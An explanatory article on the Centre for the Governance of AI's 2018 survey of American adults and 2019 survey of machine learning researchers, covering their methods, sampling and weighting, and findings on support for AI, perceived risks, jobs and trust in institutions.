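# The Centre for the Governance of AI's surveys of the American public and machine learning researchers

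## Who ran the surveys, and how to read them

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that studies the political problems of artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually need human intelligence. In June 2018 its researchers polled 2,000 American adults about AI. In September and October 2019 they and colleagues elsewhere put many of the same questions to researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and 524 answered. Both surveys took place before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Before giving an opinion, the American respondents read about uses of AI such as spam filters, translation and film recommendations.

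### GovAI, the authors and the funders

In 2018 GovAI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary institute at the University of Oxford whose founding director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. GovAI later became independent. Its main interest was what its staff called transformative AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the report on the public survey, Zhang and Dafoe describe this as systems whose long-term effects may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. Because of this interest, the public survey covered machines that outdo people at almost all work and the possibility of human extinction, as well as data privacy and self-driving cars.

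Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed the public survey. Zhang was then a doctoral candidate in political science at Yale and a research affiliate of GovAI, and Dafoe was GovAI's director. The polling company YouGov collected the answers. Dafoe, Zhang, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania designed the researcher survey, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The other two authors, Noemi Dreksler of GovAI and Lauren Kahn of Pennsylvania, helped to write the article, and Dreksler analysed the data with Zhang.

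The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the foundation Good Ventures paid for the public survey. The same Fund helped pay for the researcher survey, along with the Open Philanthropy Project, which made a grant to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, and the Minerva Research Initiative, through which the US Department of Defense supports social science. In a short version of the article for a 2022 conference, with the same title, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2022) added the CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars Program to the funders and thanked Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for research support. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI named Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute as funders of the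 centre, not of the survey in particular.

Some of these sponsors clearly had an interest in the subject. Open Philanthropy funded work on the risks of advanced AI, and the 2019 questionnaire asked researchers how they felt about military projects. The authors say they alone are responsible for the research, and they published the wording of their questions, so readers can check it for bias.

### Why they asked

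When Zhang and Dafoe wrote their report, most discussion of AI policy came from technologists and officials. Public opinion had shaped American policy on immigration, trade, war and climate change, and Zhang and Dafoe expected it to gain influence over AI policy too.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) developed the argument in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for a 2020 conference. Companies, governments and campaign groups had by then issued dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI, and Zhang and Dafoe pointed out that many of the principles conflict. A designer who wants the most accurate predictions, for example, may have to treat groups less equally. Anyone who turns such principles into rules has to choose between them, and voters disagree about the choices. Zhang and Dafoe gave the example of facial recognition. Democrats opposed its use by the police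 much more than Republicans did, and several heavily Democratic states and cities had adopted or proposed moratoriums.

Zhang and Dafoe also reasoned that trust in whoever builds and manages AI could affect its regulation. In studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology, people who distrusted the companies and regulators in charge tended to see more risk in the technology or to oppose it. This is why so much of both questionnaires concerns trust in particular institutions. A 2018 poll could not test these predictions about politics, but it could provide a baseline for later surveys. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced the report, it said that GovAI planned regular surveys in the United States, China and the European Union.

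The reason for surveying researchers was different, because 524 people are too few to sway an election. Zhang and colleagues saw them as an expert community like those that had helped develop norms for nuclear weapons and for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Researchers can spot new risks early, devise technical remedies and choose their employers. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to develop computer vision for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew it. The example shows that refusal by staff can work, but it fits the survey imperfectly. The signatories all worked for one company, in any kind of job, while the survey went to people who had published conference papers, many of whom worked in universities.

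### What existed before

Pollsters had asked about AI before, mostly in passing or about one problem at a time, such as autonomous weapons or facial recognition. In 2017 the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked EU residents about robots and AI, including whether these are technologies that "require careful management". Zhang and Dafoe copied that question to compare Americans with Europeans. Also in 2017, the American polling company Morning Consult found that 51% of Americans supported continuing AI research and 31% opposed it, though nearly half said they were unfamiliar with AI. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, ran polls in 2018, around the same time as GovAI. When Brookings asked who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed, half of respondents did not know or would not say.

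Zhang and Dafoe thought they could make survey results easier to compare. If one pollster asks whether people worry about surveillance and another asks whether they would ban armed robots, the two percentages don't show which problem matters more to the public. In the GovAI survey, they asked the same questions about each of 13 problems. They also reused a question from eight surveys that the US National Science Foundation ran between 1983 and 2003. It had asked Americans whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminate, and Zhang and Dafoe asked the same about "automation and AI".

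The survey of researchers had a precedent in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, conducted chiefly to collect forecasts of AI progress. Zhang and Dafoe were among its five authors. The 2019 survey chose people in the same way, contacting researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the two largest, widely cited and general conferences in the field. Most of the wording of its governance questions was new to this group.

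| | Public survey | Researcher survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 6 to 14 June 2018 | 16 September to 13 October 2019 |
| Population | American adults | Authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, plus 2015 authors who took part in the 2016 survey |
| Respondents | 2,000, matched from 2,387 interviews | 524 of 3,030 people invited (17%) |
| Mode | Online, through YouGov's panel | Questionnaire by email invitation |
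| Publications | Report, January 2019 (Zhang and Dafoe); conference paper, 2020 (Zhang and Dafoe) | Journal article, 2021 (Zhang and colleagues); extended abstract, 2022 (Zhang and colleagues) |

### From a list of people to a percentage

A sampling frame is the list or population from which a surveyor chooses people to survey. For the survey of researchers, it was a list of conference authors. Engineers who built AI products but never published at NeurIPS or ICML could not be invited, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may give such people too little weight.

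No comparable list of American adults exists, so YouGov started with the 2016 American Community Survey, a very large survey by the US Census Bureau, and drew from it a target set of people whose make-up resembles that of the country. YouGov cannot interview those people, so it interviewed 2,387 members of its own panel of volunteers, who answer questionnaires online. It then selected a matched sample, the 2,000 interviewees who best resembled the target set in gender, age, race and education.

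Matching is never exact, and weighting corrects some of the remaining mismatch by counting some answers more than others. If a sample has too few young men without a degree, for instance, each one counts for slightly more than one person. YouGov first used age, gender, race, education and region to estimate how likely each kind of person was to belong to the target set rather than the panel sample, and adjusted the weights accordingly. It then adjusted them again to fit the 2016 presidential vote and the combinations of gender, age, race and education in the population. The effect was usually small. Of 638 people whom Zhang and Dafoe asked about the US military, 306 had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in it to develop AI in the public interest, which is 48.0% before weighting and 49.4% after.

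Matching and weighting cannot correct for a difference that the surveyor does not measure. Everyone on an online panel uses the internet and is willing to fill in questionnaires online, which could matter in a poll about technology. After weighting, 36% of the respondents reported a college course in computer science, a degree in computer science or engineering, or programming experience. YouGov did not match or weight on technical background, so if its panel was more technical than the country as a whole, the published percentages still reflect that difference.

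The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. For the researchers it was 17%, or 524 out of 3,030. The public survey has no equivalent figure, because Zhang and Dafoe report how many people YouGov interviewed but not how many it approached. The drop from 2,387 to 2,000 respondents came from matching, not refusals. A low response rate biases the results only if non-respondents think differently from respondents, an error called non-response bias. Suppose 60% of the researchers who answered held some view, but only 50% of the others did. The figure for all 3,030 would then be about 52%, and the published 60% would be eight points too high. The survey team could look up where non-respondents worked and how often others cited them, but not what they thought.

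### Why each person saw only some of the questions

Zhang and Dafoe wrote that they "aimed for breadth over depth", which made for a long questionnaire. They had three questions about each of the 13 problems: how likely it was to affect many people in the United States, how likely it was to affect many people around the world, and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it. Answering all 39 questions would have been tiring, so each respondent saw five problems, chosen and ordered at random, and answered 15 questions. Because of this random selection, the people who judged any one problem are a random subset of the whole sample and can represent it.

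Each respondent rated only some of the items, so each figure is based on fewer people than the full sample. With 2,000 respondents each rating five problems out of 13, about 770 people would be expected to judge each problem, and the actual numbers run from 738 to 807. For confidence in institutions to develop AI, each person rated five out of 15, which leaves about 670 per institution. According to the report's text, the second list, of institutions that might manage AI, also had 15 entries, but the questionnaire shows 13, and the published counts for those 13 add up to exactly 10,000, or five per respondent. The groups were smaller in the survey of researchers, where at most 524 people each rated five problems out of 13, giving about 200 answers per problem.

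Those group sizes set the margin of error, the range around an estimate that reflects chance in sampling. For a simple random sample the usual formula, at the 95% level, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave the answer and n the number of people asked. For the US military p is 0.49 and n is 638:

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 638) ≈ 0.039

The estimate of 49% therefore has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, giving a range of 45% to 53%. Across many repeats of the survey, about 95 in 100 ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure. Weighting usually widens the range somewhat, because a few heavily weighted people affect the result more. The margin is closer to 2 points for a question that all 2,000 people answered, and about 7 points for one that 200 researchers answered.

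The margin of error matters most for rankings. University researchers came out at 50% on the same question, one point ahead of the military, but the sample is far too small to tell which of them Americans trusted more. The margin measures only chance error, so it would be the same size if the panel were unrepresentative or the wording loaded.

Many results are given as averages rather than percentages. A trust score, for instance, is the mean answer on a scale from 0 (no trust or confidence) to 3 (a great deal). To calculate these means, the authors assigned the overall average to everyone who answered "don't know". This doesn't change the mean, but it hides how many people had no opinion, which was about one in five for little-known bodies. The percentages do show how many people answered "don't know".

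The surveyors also used random assignment to run survey experiments, in which the wording of a question, or the text before it, varies at random between respondents. About a third of the Americans read that "AI and robots" require careful management, a third read the statement about AI alone, and a third read it about robots alone. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

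Zhang and Dafoe also preregistered their work. Before analysing the answers, they deposited their analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public website for research records. The researcher survey was also preregistered. With 2,000 people, dozens of questions and 11 background traits, an analyst who tries enough combinations will find some that look significant by luck, and a plan on record makes it harder to present those results as if they had been planned. Zhang and Dafoe say they preregistered "nearly all" of the analysis in the conference paper. The exception is a test of whether people who trust the institutions behind AI are also more supportive of its development, which they label exploratory.

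## June 2018: what Americans thought of AI and its dangers

Zhang and Dafoe call the public survey "nationally representative", though its 2,000 respondents were volunteers on YouGov's panel, not a random sample of American adults. YouGov used matching and weighting to make them resemble the adult population.

### What "representative" means for a volunteer panel

On an opt-in panel, most of the selection happens when people decide whether to join, and nobody knows how many Americans came across YouGov's panel and ignored it. YouGov could calculate the share of invited members who answered this survey, but that would measure participation only within its panel.

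"Representative" therefore means that the sample resembles the country in the traits YouGov adjusted for. In the last step of weighting, YouGov combined two genders with four categories each of age, race and education, making 128 groups that averaged fewer than 16 respondents each. The method assumes that panel members in each group think about AI much as other Americans in that group do. Nobody can check this directly, because no census or election records what Americans think about AI. If the panel was more technical than the country, the survey probably overstates enthusiasm for AI.

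Weighting by presidential vote keeps a sample with too many Clinton voters from exaggerating support for AI, since Democrats were more favourable to it than Republicans with similar backgrounds. Here too the weights made little difference, lowering support for developing AI from 41.3% to 40.9%. The online version of *Appendix A*, which describes the report's methods, gives the location of the data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers can try different weights.

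### Support for developing AI

Respondents first read a short definition of AI, including that it can work "without explicit human instructions". They then saw five current uses of AI, picked at random from a list of 14. When asked how much they supported or opposed the development of AI, 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither, and 10% didn't know. Few people felt strongly, with 13% choosing "strongly support" and 9% "strongly oppose".

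Supporters outnumbered opponents by almost two to one, but more than a third of the public took no side. Public opinion looks more favorable in polls that leave less room for indifference. In a 2018 poll by Northeastern University and Gallup, which reported no neutral or undecided group, 77% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on how people work and live over the next ten years, and 23% expected a negative one.

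Most of the 14 examples were benign, such as translating languages, diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam, detecting plagiarism, playing computer games and spotting abusive messages. The examples most likely to worry people were perhaps identifying people from photos and helping to run factories and warehouses. None concerned weapons, criminal sentencing, hiring or fake news, all of which came up later in the questionnaire. This selection could plausibly have raised support.

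Other parts of the questionnaire may have reduced support. The survey opened with questions about global disasters, and 573 respondents rated the "harmful consequences" of AI before they reached the question on support. The phrase about machines acting without instructions could also have put people off. Morning Consult's 2017 poll found a broadly similar balance of support and opposition, which is weak evidence that the examples did not create the supporters' lead.

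The survey had no comparison group that read only the definition, or a list of harmful uses, which would have settled the matter. A partial test is possible because the examples were chosen at random and about 714 people would have seen each one. An analyst could, for example, compare people who read about disease diagnosis with people who did not. Zhang and Dafoe don't report such a comparison. GovAI's later overview of the field, *What does the public think about AI*, warns that survey results depend heavily on how questions are framed, as well as on sampling and timing.

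### Who supported it

Support differed considerably between groups. The table gives four of the largest or most discussed gaps and the estimate for each from a multiple regression, which is meant to separate traits that often occur together.

| Trait | Share who supported developing AI | Difference after controls, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Four-year degree 57%; high school or less 29% | 0.18 |
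| Household income | Over $100,000 59%; under $30,000 33% | 0.16 |
| Computer science or programming experience | With 58%; without 31% | 0.30 |
| Gender | Men 47%; women 35% | 0.17 |

The regression predicts each person's support from all 11 background traits, adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each. The amount for a college degree is an estimate of the difference in support between graduates and people with no more than high school who have the same income, gender, age and so on. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, was about 1.1 points on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), judging from the published percentages. Experience with computing was associated with about a third of a point more support, and each of the other three traits with about a fifth of a point more.

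All four differences remained after controlling for other traits. The raw gaps for education and computing experience were nearly equal, at 28 and 27 percentage points, but the education gap shrank more with the controls. Graduates tend to earn more and are more likely to have taken a computing course, so the regression's estimates for those traits capture part of their greater enthusiasm. Having some college education but no four-year degree made no difference. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans (0.20), people without a religion more than Christians (0.16), and adults under 38 more than those aged 38 to 72. Race and employment had no measurable effect.

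One college course was enough to count as having "computer science or programming experience", and only 222 of the 735 people in this group said they had programming experience. In a January 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Zhang called this standard "a lower bar" than a degree. The 195 people with a computer science or engineering degree were also favourable, at 56%, but the degree added almost nothing in the regression. Degree holders already counted as experienced, so the estimate measures only what a degree adds to that experience.

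Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs machines could more easily take over are less keen on AI. They cite an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which found that women, people with little education and low-paid workers in rich countries hold jobs at higher risk of automation. This fits the pattern, but the survey data can't be used to test the explanation because the regression includes whether people had a job but not what kind. Zhang and Dafoe also mention a competing explanation for the gender difference. American women were warier than men of genetically modified food, nuclear power and fracking too, even though few of them could have expected to lose their jobs to any of these.

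In the interview, Zhang contrasted the results with the impression from the news that people who worry about AI tend to have a technical background. Among the public, people without one were the least supportive. But a person's background is a weak predictor of their view. Judging by the test statistic for the whole regression, the 11 traits together account for only about a tenth of the variation in support.

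### The careful-management question

Far more people agreed that AI needs managing than supported its development. Across the three randomised versions of the statement, 82% agreed that the technology requires "careful management", 6% disagreed and 12% didn't know. Agreement was 84% for AI, 82% for robots and 81.5% for AI and robots together. These differences could be due to chance, so Zhang and Dafoe pooled the three groups and compared them with the answers of Europeans in 2017.

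In the European Union, 88% agreed, 7% disagreed and 5% didn't know. Agreement ranged from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands. The United States ranks near the bottom because more Americans gave no opinion. Among people who gave one, 93% agreed in both the United States and the European Union.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, particularly if they have no firm view. To measure this tendency, a surveyor can give half of the sample the opposite statement, for instance that AI needs no special management. None of the three wordings here was reversed in this way, so comparing them doesn't show how much the tendency affected the answers. The answers also ran from "totally agree" to "totally disagree" with no middle option, whereas more than a quarter of respondents had chosen the middle option when asked about their support for AI. The tendency to agree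 cannot explain most of the 82%, though, because later in the same survey no more than 27% of respondents agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, and about half disagreed.

The vagueness of the phrase is a bigger problem. An engineer who tests a program thoroughly before releasing it is managing it carefully, and so is an official who licenses it. Someone who wants a federal agency for AI and someone who wants the government to leave companies alone could both "totally agree". So the result doesn't show support for any particular law, or for any law at all. There is also no comparison with other technologies, and people might well say the same about prescription drugs or electricity.

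Most people who agreed that AI or robots need careful management did not oppose developing AI. Only 22% of respondents opposed AI development, so at least 60% must have agreed without opposing it.

### AI among 15 global risks

At the start of the survey, before reading any definition of AI, each respondent considered five of 15 global risks. Zhang and Dafoe took the risks from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2018* and simplified the descriptions. They defined a global risk as an uncertain event that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's population. Respondents judged how likely each risk was to happen within ten years, choosing from seven probability ranges, and how large its impact on several countries or industries would be, from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic).

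| Risk | Mean likelihood within ten years | Mean impact (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather events | 65% | 2.73 |
| Conflict between major countries | 60% | 2.68 |
| Terrorist attacks | 60% | 2.62 |
| Large-scale involuntary migration | 57% | 2.65 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Global recession | 56% | 2.61 |
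| Failure of regional or global governance | 55% | 2.46 |
| Water crises | 54% | 2.90 |
| Food crises | 52% | 2.76 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, tied for the lowest average likelihood. On impact, only the failure to address climate change had a lower average than AI, and the differences between AI, synthetic biology and climate change are within the margin of error. Opinions about AI varied widely, with 28% of respondents putting the chance of widespread harm below 20% and 16% putting it above 80%. About 35% thought the impact would be severe or catastrophic.

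Two oddities in the data probably do not affect the ranking much. If every risk had had an equal chance of selection, about 667 people would have rated each, but only 573 rated AI while 1,073 rated food crises. Zhang and Dafoe do not explain this. The published means also match the data only if they replaced "don't know" answers with the average for all 15 risks, which shifts individual means slightly towards the overall average. Without those answers, AI scores 44% and 2.23, slightly lower than in the table.

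Zhang and Dafoe warn against reading the probabilities literally. Added up, they imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would strike within ten years, each harming at least a tenth of humanity. People may believe the world is in a worse state than it is. They may also have taken "significant negative impact" to mean something minor, though this fits poorly with their ratings of the impact as moderate to severe. Or they may have tended to choose the middle answer, a 40 to 60% chance. That would pull all the averages towards 50% but would not by itself change their order, so AI's low rank is more reliable than the 45% figure.

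The report gives two rival explanations of that rank. The simpler is that the average American did not regard AI as a substantial global risk. Zhang and Dafoe think this would conflict with some expert assessments, and they see a case for educating the public. But in one of the assessments they cite, a World Economic Forum survey of nearly 1,000 experts, respondents also rated the harmful effects of new technologies, including AI, as less likely and less damaging than most other risks.

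The other explanation is that Americans did worry about advanced AI but expected the harm to come after the ten years. In support of this, 12% of respondents said that machines able to do almost all work better than people would be extremely bad for humanity, possibly causing extinction. But the median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of existing within ten years, so people would have to expect the harm to come some time after the machines. That is possible, but the survey did not ask about it.

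### What people thought AI was

A third possibility is that many respondents had something narrower in mind when they rated the risk of AI. After rating the global risks, and still without a definition, respondents saw a list of ten products and technologies. A quarter of the sample ticked those they thought used AI, and the rest did the same for automation, machine learning or robotics. According to Zhang and Dafoe, all ten use AI or machine learning.

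People were more likely to recognise AI in things that talk or move by themselves than in online services where it is less visible. Of the 493 who answered about AI, 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, 56% driverless cars and 55% smart speakers. Only 36% ticked Google Search, 36% photo tagging on Facebook, 29% Google Translate and 28% recommendations from Netflix or Amazon.

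Some of this was carelessness. Among respondents asked which technologies use robotics, only 62% ticked social robots and 68% industrial robots, although both have "robots" in their names. Zhang and Dafoe found that respondents who spent unusually little or unusually long on the survey ticked fewer items. The median time was 13 minutes but the mean was 105, presumably because some people left the page open. An unticked box may therefore mean "no", "not sure" or "didn't look". The low percentages make people look more ignorant than they were, but inattention alone would not produce the large gap between virtual assistants and film recommendations.

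They offer two further explanations, unfamiliarity with AI and the "AI effect", which is the tendency to stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace. In a Gallup survey, 85% of Americans reported using products that contain AI, such as navigation apps and music streaming, so these products were common enough for the effect to occur.

This also affects how to interpret the 41% support. The introduction to that question gave several examples, such as translation and film recommendations, of the kind that most people had just failed to identify as AI. Respondents were therefore judging a broader and more familiar technology than many of them had pictured when they rated global risks a few minutes earlier.

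### Automation and jobs

The survey asked respondents whether they agreed that "automation and AI" would create more jobs than they eliminate. The question continued a National Science Foundation series from 1983 to 2003, which had asked about "computers and factory automation". The original statement gave no time frame, so Zhang and Dafoe tested whether adding one changed the answers. A quarter of respondents saw the statement without a time frame, and the others saw it with one of 10, 20 or 50 years.

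| Time frame | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| 10 years | 21% | 53% | 26% |
| 20 years | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| 50 years | 22% | 54% | 24% |

The time frame made no statistically significant difference. This puzzled Zhang and Dafoe, since anyone who expects machines to take over more and more tasks should be gloomier about the next 50 years than about the next ten. They suggest that people may expect disruption at first and adjustment later. A simpler explanation may be the survey's design. Each person saw only one time frame, with no other to compare it to, so many may have answered as if the question were about machines and jobs in general.

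The share who agreed had fallen 12 percentage points since 2003. The share who disagreed was about the same as in the past, while "don't know" had risen 18 points, from roughly 7% to 25%. So the main change was that more people had no opinion, and the figures don't show that the public had turned against automation.

Even that change may be partly due to differences between the surveys. The National Science Foundation interviewed people by telephone, while YouGov's respondents answered online. Online surveys produced more "don't know" answers in some studies but not in others. The new wording also covers a wider and less familiar set of technologies, which could leave more people unsure. The report's chart of the trend shows the three groups who saw a time frame, although the older surveys had given none. If the 12-point fall comes from those groups, it would be around five points smaller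 for the group whose question most resembled the original, though that difference could be chance.

In the interview, Zhang said that news about advances in AI might have made people less hopeful about jobs, but that mapping the trend would take much more data. The series has no survey between 2003 and 2018, so it cannot show whether opinion shifted with recent news about AI or years earlier.

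## June 2018: which problems, which institutions, and China

After the general questions about AI, respondents said which problems needed managing, which institutions they trusted with AI, and how the United States should deal with China. Zhang and Dafoe's 2020 conference paper covers the problems and the institutions but not China, so the answers on China come from their 2019 report.

### The 13 problems

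Respondents read a short paragraph about each of their five problems before judging it. Of the 13 problems in the survey, five were probably familiar from the news: data privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance, the safety of self-driving cars, and "digital manipulation", which meant using AI to spread fake or harmful content online. Another three concerned decisions about individuals. A program trained on biased data may discriminate in hiring or criminal sentencing, a diagnostic program may misdiagnose a patient, and in all three cases the users may not understand how the program reached its answer.

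The other five were support for people who lose their jobs to automation, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons (military robots that attack without human control), an AI arms race between the United States and China, value alignment, and critical AI systems failure. Value alignment meant ensuring that AI systems don't unintentionally act against their users' values, for example by physically harming people. A critical failure was an accident in a military system or in infrastructure such as a power grid. Some people feared such an accident could kill at least 10% of humanity.

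Respondents answered two questions about each problem's likelihood over the next ten years, one for the United States and one for around the world, by choosing one of seven probability ranges. They rated the importance of managing each problem from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

| Problem | Mean importance (0 to 3) | "Very important" | Likelihood, US | Likelihood, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
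| Data privacy | 2.62 | 64% | 67% | 69% |
| Cyber attacks | 2.59 | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.58 | 58% | 55% | 62% |
| Surveillance | 2.56 | 59% | 69% | 71% |
| Self-driving cars | 2.56 | 59% | 62% | 61% |
| Value alignment | 2.55 | 56% | 60% | 64% |
| Hiring bias | 2.54 | 57% | 60% | 62% |
| Digital manipulation | 2.53 | 58% | 69% | 71% |
| Criminal justice bias | 2.53 | 56% | 56% | 58% |
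| Disease diagnosis | 2.52 | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| US-China arms race | 2.52 | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Jobs lost to automation | 2.50 | 54% | 62% | 65% |
| Critical AI systems failure | 2.47 | 53% | 55% | 58% |

The average importance ratings for all 13 problems fell between "somewhat important" and "very important". Zhang and Dafoe ranked the problems by multiplying each one's likelihood by its importance, which they describe as giving the two equal weight. The top four were surveillance, digital manipulation, cyber attacks and data privacy, which they noted were widely covered by the media at the time. Likelihood almost entirely determines the order, because it ranges from 55% to 69% while importance hardly varies. On importance alone, digital manipulation ties for eighth place and autonomous weapons come third. Respondents considered the top four problems the most likely to affect people, but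 didn't consistently rate them as more important to manage.

### What the ratings can rank

Each importance score has a margin of error of about 0.05 points, so two scores must differ by about 0.07 before chance is an unlikely explanation. The 0.15 gap between data privacy and critical failures is well above that threshold. The gaps between data privacy, cyber attacks and autonomous weapons are below it, as are most gaps between neighbours in the table. Thirteen problems make 78 pairs, so about four pairs would exceed the threshold by chance even if the public rated every problem the same.

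The problems differ more clearly in their likelihood scores. The margins of error are about two percentage points, small enough to distinguish three groups in the United States scores: the four leading problems at 66% to 69%, a middle group at 60% to 62%, and three problems at 55% or 56%.

The importance scores are close together partly because more than half of respondents gave every problem the highest rating. Someone who thought privacy mattered far more than hiring bias, but considered both very important, could not express the difference. The descriptions also focused on harms, and few people would say that companies and governments don't need to manage a harm carefully. Asking each person to name the one or two most urgent problems would have produced a more useful ranking. The published averages are also slightly too close together because the authors again replaced "don't know" answers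 with an overall average. Without those answers, the scores run from 2.46 to 2.63.

The low score for critical failures is odd because their description mentioned more deaths than any other. Zhang and Dafoe compare it with value alignment, which scored higher although its description mentioned only harm to individual users. They conclude that respondents gave less weight to unlikely events when judging importance. That is plausible, but the difference is 0.08 points, barely more than chance would produce. Respondents also put the chance that critical failures would affect many Americans within ten years at 55%, so they did not consider such failures unlikely. But they may have been thinking of smaller failures, such as a blackout, because the question asked about a problem that affects "large numbers of people" and not about the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

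The wording also makes the result on autonomous weapons hard to interpret. The item's title called for a ban, and the question then asked how important it was to manage "this challenge" carefully. Someone who opposed a ban could still answer "very important", so the 58% who gave that answer did not necessarily support one.

Respondents thought most of the problems were slightly more likely to affect people around the world than Americans. The largest gap was 7.6 points, for autonomous weapons. Because Zhang and Dafoe were making 13 comparisons, they divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 13. All the differences except those for data privacy and self-driving cars met this stricter threshold.

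### Older people rated everything as more important

Ratings varied far more by age than by problem. According to Zhang and Dafoe, 85% of the oldest Americans (73 and over) considered each of the problems very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. Between the highest- and lowest-rated problems, that share differed by only 11 percentage points. Both age figures are probably approximate, since each covers 13 problems. Only 176 respondents were 73 or older, so about 68 of them rated any one problem, which gives a margin of error of eight or nine points.

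Zhang and Dafoe suggest that older people's greater concern about these problems could explain why they were less supportive of developing AI. Their regressions don't fit that explanation well. After controls, people aged 38 to 53 rated importance 0.11 points higher than the youngest group, those aged 54 to 72 rated it 0.35 higher, and those aged 73 and over rated it 0.44 higher. These estimates strictly apply only to hiring bias, the baseline problem, because the model allowed the age gaps to differ between problems. If this concern were reducing support for AI, support should fall steadily with age, but all three older groups were less supportive than the youngest by similar amounts, between 0.16 and 0.18 standard deviations. Older people may just be more willing to call any public problem very important. The list included no problem unrelated to AI that could have been used to check this.

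People with a computer science or engineering degree rated the problems as less important than other people did. After controls, the difference for hiring bias was 0.35 points. Programming experience or a single college course made almost no difference. The pattern was reversed for support for AI, where experience mattered and the degree added almost nothing. This contrast counts against another of the authors' suggestions, that graduates in these subjects support AI because they see fewer problems with it.

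### Trust to develop AI and trust to manage it

Respondents then said how much confidence they had in each institution "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" and, in a separate question, how much they had in each to manage the development and use of AI in the public's best interests. For example, a company that writes a program develops AI, while a regulator that decides who may use the program manages it.

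Zhang and Dafoe used different lists for the two questions because some institutions seemed inappropriate for one of them. Only seven entries appear on both lists: technology companies in general, five named companies, and intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They included CERN because some policy researchers had proposed a politically neutral AI research centre modelled on it. The table combines the answers "a great deal" and "a fair amount" of confidence.

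| Institution | Confidence to develop AI | No confidence | Confidence to manage AI | No confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | 13% | not asked | not asked |
| US military | 49% | 14% | not asked | not asked |
| Technology companies | 44% | 15% | 42% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 18% | 38% | 24% |
| Research organisations such as CERN | 41% | 17% | 37% | 20% |
| Amazon | 40% | 22% | 35% | 25% |
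| Non-profits such as OpenAI | 40% | 14% | not asked | not asked |
| Google | 39% | 22% | 33% | 25% |
| National Security Agency | 38% | 23% | not asked | not asked |
| Apple | 37% | 22% | 33% | 24% |
| FBI | 35% | 27% | not asked | not asked |
| CIA | 35% | 26% | not asked | not asked |
| NATO | 30% | 23% | not asked | not asked |
| US civilian government | 30% | 24% | not asked | not asked |
| Facebook | 19% | 41% | 21% | 37% |
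| Partnership on AI | not asked | not asked | 39% | 16% |
| Scientific organisations such as AAAI | not asked | not asked | 38% | 15% |
| United Nations | not asked | not asked | 29% | 32% |
| International organisations | not asked | not asked | 28% | 27% |
| US federal government | not asked | not asked | 27% | 32% |
| US state governments | not asked | not asked | 27% | 30% |

The Partnership on AI is an association of technology companies, academics and campaign groups, and AAAI is a scientific society for AI researchers. OpenAI was a non-profit in June 2018 and announced a partly commercial structure in March 2019.

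Zhang and Dafoe describe these levels of trust as low to moderate, and point out that only university researchers had the confidence of a majority. Their count treats "don't know" answers as a lack of confidence. Among those who gave an opinion, 59% had confidence in university researchers to develop AI, 56% in the military and 51% in technology companies. No institution reached 50% for managing AI, even in this group.

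The descriptions may have raised confidence in some of the lesser-known organisations. Respondents who moved the mouse over a name could read that OpenAI "seeks to develop safe AI" and that AAAI promotes the responsible use of AI. The survey gave no such descriptions for the CIA, the FBI or the companies. Only 14% said they had no confidence in non-profits such as OpenAI, but this figure is also low partly because 23% answered "don't know".

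About 15 percentage points more Americans trusted technology companies than trusted the federal government to manage AI. Zhang and Dafoe give 41% and 26% in their text, but their detailed tables add up to 41.8% and 27.1%; dropping the decimals before adding would explain the difference. The comparison could matter for regulation because work by Hans Pitlik and Ludek Kouba (2015), cited in the conference paper, suggests that people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than major companies. Americans in this survey trusted the federal government less than "tech companies", although most also agreed that AI needs careful management.

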